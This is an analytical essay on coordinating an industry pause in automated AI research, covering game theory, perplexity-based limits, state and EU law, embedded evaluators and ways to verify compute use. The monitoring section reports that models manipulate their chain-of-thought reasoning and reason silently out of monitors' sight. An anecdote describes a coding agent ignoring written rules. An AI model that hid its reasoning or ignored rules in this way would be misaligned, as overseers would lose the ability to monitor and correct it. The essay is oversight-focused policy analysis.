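### When two firms would both rather stop

Suppose firms A and B are both close to building an automated researcher, and each has to decide whether to stop without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

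| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both firms stop, they avoid the danger and neither falls behind the other. If only one stops, the firm that continues gains a lead but has a risky system, so its payoff is 8. The firm that stopped gets nothing, because it has lost its position and its rival's system may still cause a disaster. If both continue, they split the market and both face the danger.

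Suppose two firms each get a payoff of 10 if both stop and 4 if both race. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Neither firm would gain by breaking a joint stop, because its payoff would fall from 10 to 8. But if both are already racing, neither will stop alone, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both outcomes are stable, so the firms can get stuck racing even though each would prefer that they both stop.

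Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will stop. A expects 10q from stopping and 8q + 4(1 − q) from continuing, so it stops only if q is above two thirds. If q is 60 percent, A expects 6 from stopping and 6.4 from continuing, so it continues even though it wants both companies to stop and thinks B probably will.

B's doubts about A make this worse. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B wants a joint stop and, if B does, an 80 percent chance that it trusts A enough to act on it. A then puts the chance of B stopping at 64 percent, just under what A needs to stop. The firms can still race even if both want to stop and each knows that the other probably does.

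If both firms would rather win than stop together, with 12s in place of the two 8s, each continues even if it is certain that the other will stop. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a conditional pledge cannot solve it without a penalty or a quick way to catch cheating. If B could discover A's breach within days and resume work, A would get little of the 12 before both firms were back at 4.

Which table applies depends on how dangerous each company's leaders think automated research is, and they may disagree. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", but that he was not endorsing a great acceleration as the right collective choice. Under both tables, a company that expects its rivals to continue would behave this way.

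The companies have some reason to expect that. In February 2026, Anthropic objected to certain military uses of its models, and the Trump administration cut ties with it. Anthropic's rivals gained from its refusal. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and Google followed, according to Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* OpenAI said it had negotiated its safeguards independently.

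### From a wish to a plan

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might collectively agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with an international body to back the agreement. It did not specify a limit or commit OpenAI to one.

In June 2026, alongside its conditional offer to slow down, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can't make promises for their employers, but a company that ignores them risks losing some of the people who signed.

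Pachocki's essay of 6 September went further than Anthropic's offer in that its commitment did not depend on anyone else. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But "as needed" leaves the decision to OpenAI, and he said the company would continue to pursue automated research. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

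Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and eventually including other countries. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also raised the possibility of a global pause while governments negotiated, but thought such an agreement unlikely.

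Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, and Altman matched the commitment on evaluators. None of this required anyone to slow down. In its prospectus, filed the following month, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

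Altman set a stricter condition at the United Nations Security Council that September, saying developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. On 4 November he wrote that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Taken literally, the condition would apply to OpenAI whatever its rivals did, but he did not say who would judge a developer's case.

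Pachocki's proposal of 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is more definite. He asks developers to agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and on what they must achieve in monitoring before they pass each limit. He also wants developers to share rules for testing such models and for challenging the arguments that they are safe, and to have these rules in place before anyone uses the models.

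Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November. They endorsed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, but developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They did not promise that OpenAI would observe a limit if the others refused.

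### What perplexity measures

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the developer scores it on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on over N tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

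A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss. Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Its average loss is about 1.07, mostly because of the third token. Its perplexity is about 2.9, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

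OpenAI publishes the loss itself, which it calls log-perplexity. It kept the test sample of its own code out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI does not give the base of its logarithm, so the table's third column assumes natural logarithms. That column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to the correct token.

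| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Major new capabilities, not yet known |

The differences look small, but a model makes thousands of such predictions in a long answer. Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the loss fell, although nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which value. The range in the last row is a forecast, as Exame points out, and Pachocki did not propose it as the first limit.

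Basing a joint limit on loss has two advantages. Developers can often forecast a large model's loss by training much smaller ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so the limit could apply before an expensive training run begins. Loss also falls whether the improvement comes from people, AI agents or more computing power. Companies would therefore not have to settle how much of a speed-up AI had caused, a question that made Anthropic's own threshold hard to apply.

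A limit on computing power would be easier to explain but would not account for better algorithms. If AI produced the "avalanche" of pretraining advances that Pachocki thinks possible, a company could build a far more capable model with the same number of chips, and the change could be detected only by measuring the model itself.

### The monitoring milestone

Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of what developers should achieve before passing the first limit. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI uses monitors to read these steps. It avoids rewarding or punishing their content during training, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide a bad plan there.

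By September, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI could rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and the company has to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and as pretraining improves, they can do more without writing anything out.

Because of that last problem, perplexity is a better match for the milestone than it first appears. A monitor can read the reasoning that a model writes down but not what the model works out silently, and better pretraining increases what it can work out silently. A limit on perplexity would therefore hold back the kind of progress that current monitors are worst at tracking, but it would not address the other two problems.

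International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The phrase "a successor" to the current monitors could describe any new tool. A usable milestone would need a numerical threshold, such as the share of planted sabotage that monitors must catch, and a tester who does not work for the developer.

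### Objections to the yardstick

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would remove this difference.

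Differences in training data are harder to remove. A model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model trained on more ordinary prose. Under a limit, a company would also benefit from making its model look less capable than it is, which it could do by training on less of the kind of text the test contains. The companies would need a varied test set that none of them controlled.

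Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the company's access to the test set a special case. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also warned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

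The most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering the score. Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's published graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two, including reasoning models. The difference may look smaller than it was partly because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, if the company did not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact, but the large effect of reasoning training is not in dispute.

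The other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity could fill this gap, but each one brings back the arguments about tasks and baselines that using a single number was supposed to avoid.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows the minimum. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.40. Limits spaced 0.05 apart could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability as models approached the minimum.

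These problems would be easier to judge if someone had proposed a specific limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave neither a value nor a date for the limits he urged. The companies have begun to discuss how each could tell that another had stopped, but they have not agreed where to stop. Until they do, a company that supports common limits can continue without breaking any promise.

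### Marketing, rivalry and real costs

Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of Amodei's September essay. The timing suggests this reading, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus not to treat the essay as a description of its plans. The November essay fits this reading less well, because by then Anthropic had sold its shares and was delaying a model and moving staff, including senior technical leaders, to safety work.

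OpenAI has also made sacrifices. Brockman said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale to 2027, telling Fortune that a sale now would be ill-advised given concerns about the safety of advanced systems. OpenAI also gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing the perplexity scores. These steps don't prove that OpenAI would observe a common limit, but it could have done much less if it were interested only in publicity.

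Others suspect the companies of trying to hold back competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who argued that Amodei's legislative proposals would let established companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". A newcomer might struggle to pass expensive tests that its larger competitors helped design.

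A simple capability limit would have the opposite effect, because the leader reaches it first. If the limit were a loss of 0.75, OpenAI, with a model at about 0.76, would have almost no room left for better pretraining, while Microsoft could continue from 0.819 until it had nearly caught up. Based on those two scores, OpenAI's proposed rule would hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. But Anthropic and Google have not published their scores, and if Anthropic's best model has a lower loss than OpenAI's, the rule would stop Anthropic first.

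Anthropic's silence may have an innocent explanation. Mowshowitz notes that securities law restricts what a newly listed company can safely say, and that Anthropic's quiet period after its share sale lasts until 14 December. He still wants it to publish its scores or explain why perplexity is a poor measure. Microsoft, also a listed company, has already published a score, so whether Anthropic does either after that date will be a simple test of its interest in coordination.

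Amodei also tries to spread restraint through what he calls a race to the top. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic over a rival because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the rival why. He says other companies then take much more interest in the practice. This may work when adopting the practice would be less of a burden to a company than losing a good researcher. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too.

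### Where agreement stops

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His position is that each company can look after its own models. That may be enough for a fault in one product, but every company would still have the doubts described in the payoff table. Google's leaders have been more open to slowing down together, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

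President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He sees the race as one between countries, so a joint stop by American companies looks to him like one side stopping while the other continues. He has not opposed every kind of cooperation. Under the White House accord, companies agreed to develop common safety standards, and Altman suggested discussing perplexity there.

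China's response gave little reason to expect a wider agreement soon. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Amodei had indeed written that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. The size of that lead also limits how long American companies could stop if Chinese companies did not. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so Chinese developers could catch up within a year of a complete American stop if they kept up their present pace.

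## Binding the pledges by law and outside verification

A government can impose a limit that companies have failed to agree on, and punish a company that ignores it. But the laws that American states and the European Union have passed so far mostly require a developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. Whether these laws could stop work on an automated researcher therefore depends largely on the rules the developer chose to write.

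### California and the states that followed

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, which safeguards they apply and how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, by default every three months. Few other rules cover internal use, where an automated researcher would do most of its work.

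SB 53 makes it illegal to break a published framework, but it doesn't set a threshold or require anyone to halt. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. The law doesn't name AI research automation, though a company could fit it under the last category.

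A company can also change its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could delete a halt rule, continue the work the next day and explain the change a month later. Anthropic's policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

The duty to comply applies most clearly to the frameworks that companies write for SB 53, so a company can keep its most demanding promise outside the text that the state enforces. OpenAI's halt rule is in its Preparedness Framework, while the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote to comply with the law lets it continue if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53. A company still may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever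 it makes them.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. At its third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million in under eight minutes. The law probably does more to increase the chance that violations are detected, because it protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

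New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows the Californian model, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. The ban would have been poorly suited to an automated researcher anyway, because a company might never deploy one to customers.

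Later state laws concern auditing. California's SB 813 was originally a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that assess AI developers, and AB 1405 was originally a plan to register AI auditors. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to break its framework secretly, but a company whose framework has no rule requiring it to halt could automate all its research and still pass.

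### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta has refused to sign. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control, and the Code names AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible cause of losing control. It sets no separate threshold for research automation.

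Signatories may keep developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest thing to a pause pledge in existing law, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can revise them if it records its reasons and informs the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company with $68 billion in revenue. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which would stop European sales but not research at the company's American offices. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a company that used its automated researcher only internally could argue that the Act didn't cover it.

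### Deceptive promises and the White House accord

A company that breaks its pledge may also have deceived people. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that mislead consumers about something relevant to their choices. It usually begins by obtaining an order governing the company's future conduct, and can seek fines if the company violates that order. An order could therefore make a voluntary pledge binding, but only after the company had broken it once.

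Investors face the obstacles described earlier, including having to show that a promise was misleading when the company made it. Federal law also protects a listed company's predictions and plans when they come with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a promise in the prospectus protects investors better than one in a later essay.

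President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it creates no legal duties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and assign oversight to an independent board committee. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to computer systems as risks, but doesn't mention the automation of AI research.

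According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies have no common auditor or testing method. Amazon didn't sign, although it released its own large model, Ergo, two months later. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord may still lead to binding rules, because its signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027.

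| Instrument | Required response to AI research automation | Can the company rewrite its own rule? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whatever its framework promises | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Whatever its framework promises | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Stop if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Yes, if it informs the AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide revenue |
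| White House accord | None | Yes | None |

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has moved from asking for disclosure to asking for a government veto. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent tests of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay their deployment. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover four catastrophic risks, including AI-accelerated AI development. The November essay goes further by including training and internal use.

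Amodei describes the essay as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Its first principle is that companies should assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and should disclose serious incidents. The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. The third would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators.

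The fourth principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a smaller version of this rule. Under the proposal, a qualified agency could extend the legal waiting period.

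The fifth principle comes closest to a legally binding pause pledge. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, then block the training or deployment of models that exceeded a threshold without those safeguards. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no specific values. If the agency set a threshold for automated research, companies could no longer decide for themselves whether they had crossed it. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, and let states set stricter requirements than federal law.

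The waiting period may delay superintelligence less than it appears to. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait postponed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". Both delays fall well short of that, though the exact figures depend on one forecasting model.

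The wording "significantly more capable" could also create a loophole. Suppose the law required a wait for any model at least 10 percent better than its predecessor on some agreed scale. A company could make five improvements of 4 percent each without waiting and end up with a model almost 22 percent better. If the law instead compared each model with the last one that had completed a wait, the third improvement would trigger a new wait, because 1.04³ is about 1.12.

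### Bills in Congress

The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, contains much of Amodei's second principle. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Amodei's fifth principle would allow the government to act earlier. An automated researcher might be dangerous because of what it would help to build a year later, and a court could easily find that such a risk was not imminent.

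Other proposals would ban the capability. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed. Senator Ruben Gallego wants to outlaw AI that trains itself and negotiate an arms-control agreement with China and Russia, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

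A ban on self-improving AI is hard to write. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and OpenAI's agents already monitor the company's training runs. A broad definition would outlaw current practice at every large developer. If the ban covered only research done without any people, it would not apply to a laboratory that kept a few staff to approve its agents' plans.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, including dozens of Republicans. Some incoming committee chairs are also lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.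 The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues that automated AI research is too urgent for the usual process and calls for such a panel specifically to deal with it.

### What embedded evaluators can see

A legal duty to stop is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company has obeyed it. The first part of Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, an idea he borrowed from banking, where supervisors work permanently inside some large banks. In September he described the evaluators' job as checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess finished models and how the company trains them.

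Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but may remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly dispute the removal without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than those of METR's investigation between August and October, when Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public.

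METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

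These evaluators could check the 14-day wait fairly directly. They would need to know when training of the new model ended, who could use it during the next two weeks and for which projects. They could then read a random sample of its sessions to check whether the work labelled as safety research really was safety research. Anthropic could make the checking easier by blocking the new model from the computers its capability teams use. Tech Trenches describes a similar approach to coding agents. One agent twice ignored a written rule in capital letters, and the blogger now treats written rules as requests and relies on software that blocks forbidden actions.

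Six METR staff can check only a limited amount. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience to draw on. He expects the METR staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They are also there by invitation. Before the agreement, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a lot of control over what reviewers could publish, and both companies still choose their own evaluators. A law could make evaluators much less dependent on the companies by letting a public agency assign them and pay them from a levy on the industry.

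### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Evaluators inside a company can read its records, but a rival or a foreign government would want proof that the records were complete. Large training runs are well suited to such verification because they occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check them without requiring developers to hand over the model.

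First, the inspectors establish how many advanced chips the company has, using sales records and visits to its data centres. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, a short string of characters that changes completely if the weights change but can't be used to reconstruct them. The company keeps a full record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then choose a few stretches of the run and repeat them on secure computers that both sides trust, and the weights never leave those computers. If a repeated stretch produces weights that match the fingerprint, the company's account of that part is very probably true.

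Inspectors can check a random sample of a company's computing instead of all of it. If a secret run used 1 percent of the computing power and inspectors compared 300 randomly chosen chip-hours with the company's records, the chance of finding at least one hour of the run would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the run used only 0.1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent. Random checks can therefore expose a secret run large enough to produce a frontier model, provided the inspectors know about all the chips. Nobody has yet used such a system to enforce a limit on AI companies, and governments that suspect each other of spying would have to trust much of the necessary hardware and software.

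### Why research automation is harder to observe

Automated research leaves traces that are much less distinctive. An agent designing an experiment uses the same chips, in much the same way, as one answering a customer's question. The experiments may be small and number in the thousands. A random check can find work the company left out of its records, but it can't reveal the purpose of work the company recorded under a misleading name.

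Agents' research during a pause can also produce ideas, which inspectors would not detect even by counting every chip. If the agents discover a better training method, the company can write it down and use it when the pause ends.

Whether a threshold has been reached also depends on how much the human staff contribute, which computing records don't show. An evaluator would have to look at who chose the experiments, how often staff rejected an agent's plan, and whether results got worse when staff stopped intervening. A person who approves 200 plans a day is formally in charge but may not be reading them. Interviews and agent logs can help, but using them requires judgement and a great deal of access. METR lacks access to model architecture, so its staff may see that a model has improved without seeing which design change improved it or whether an agent proposed that change.

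Some public body would have to develop these measurements before a law could rely on them. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 gave the task of measuring recursive self-improvement to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint presents its steps as a list of duties, even though later steps depend on earlier ones that it doesn't mention. A limit on research automation has the same problem. Until somebody can measure research automation consistently, verification will work better for simpler substitutes, such as whether a company has started a large training run or given a new model access to its research clusters.

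### Promises a company cannot take back alone

Without waiting for Congress, a company could give an outside body a veto over any change that weakens its pause pledge, so that the people under pressure to continue couldn't rewrite it alone. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework currently does this. The body would need enough information to judge a request, funding that didn't depend on annual payments from the company, and members with no stake in the company's growth. It could still approve a bad change, but the company would have to persuade people who gained nothing from it.

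Such a veto would be strongest in the corporate charter. In Delaware, the board can't amend a charter on matters like this without shareholder approval, and the charter can require a larger majority or the consent of a particular class of shares. Anthropic already uses its charter to reserve board seats for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It could add a clause requiring the trust's consent before the company weakened a pause rule or trained a model past an agreed limit. The trust would offer weak protection, though, if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

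A charter clause also has to be clear enough for a court to apply. "The company shall not automate AI research unsafely" would invite years of litigation. It would be much easier to enforce a rule that bars the company from starting a pretraining run above a stated size without an evaluator's certificate, though that rule would cover only part of the problem.

A financial bond would attack the incentive directly. The company would place money with an independent holder and lose it if an arbitrator found that it had broken its pledge. In the earlier inequality, a bond B raises the penalty from L to L + B, so the company stops if

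p × (L + B) + H > G.

Suppose a company would gain 320 from continuing, with self-inflicted harm of 20, an existing penalty of 300 and a 50 percent chance of detection. Without a bond, its expected loss from continuing is 170, which is less than the gain, so it continues. It stops only if the bond is larger than 300. Better detection allows a smaller bond, and at a 90 percent chance of detection, 34 would be enough.

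A leading AI company could gain tens of billions of dollars by breaking its pledge, so a bond of a few million would do little to deter it. Anthropic, which held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, could afford a much larger one. A forfeited bond should go to someone who couldn't profit from a false accusation, which rules out competitors. Courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far larger than the harm done to the other party, so lawyers would have to structure the bond carefully. The bond would add little if the company could choose the arbitrator.

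No leading developer is known to have posted such a bond. A company that expects to keep its pledge would lose only the use of the money, so refusing to post a bond would be some evidence that the company doesn't expect to keep it. But a company might also refuse for an innocent reason, such as fear that a badly worded trigger would cost it billions for harmless work.

### The case against binding rules

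That fear applies even more to laws, because legislators find it hard to correct a bad threshold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in its own research threshold within six weeks, but a legislature might take years to make a similar correction.

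Computing thresholds have already become outdated. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, includes the complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, when current frontier models use about 10²⁷. That threshold could cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for frontier models. But under the June framework, as Quartz described it, a company would also have to earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, which would exclude most small developers. Letting an agency update the thresholds would help keep them current, but it would also give that agency a great deal of power. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy and none to the officials who could switch it off. A right of appeal, published reasons for decisions and an expiry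 date for the agency's powers would answer part of this objection.

Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. American rules wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory, and Hot Air cites an index that puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei therefore wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. This could extend the American lead and give companies time to be careful, but it would also give Chinese leaders another reason to see the proposals as an attempt to hold their country back.

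Lifland and his colleagues think the American lead is too short for a domestic slowdown to be enough. They favour an immediate pause, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. Companies would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the less drastic suggestion of using the official dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. China's AI safety framework warns of a trend toward recursive self-improvement, so the two governments at least recognise the same danger. Verification technology would be worth developing even without an agreement, because neither side could accept one quickly if the tools didn't exist.

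Critics also suspect that the companies want rules they can shape. Hot Air argues that the outside auditors belong to the same movement as Anthropic and share its funders, so mandatory audits would put Anthropic's allies in charge of its competitors. METR publicly found Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, which counts against the claim that it does the company's bidding. But there are few qualified evaluators, and people move between evaluation work and the laboratories. Under the Frontier Act, Congress's watchdog would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

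Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Which objection applies depends on the law. Costly audits for every developer would favour the largest companies, while a limit on capability would restrict the leading companies first. A government worried about regulatory capture could start with the limit and audit only the companies close to reaching it.
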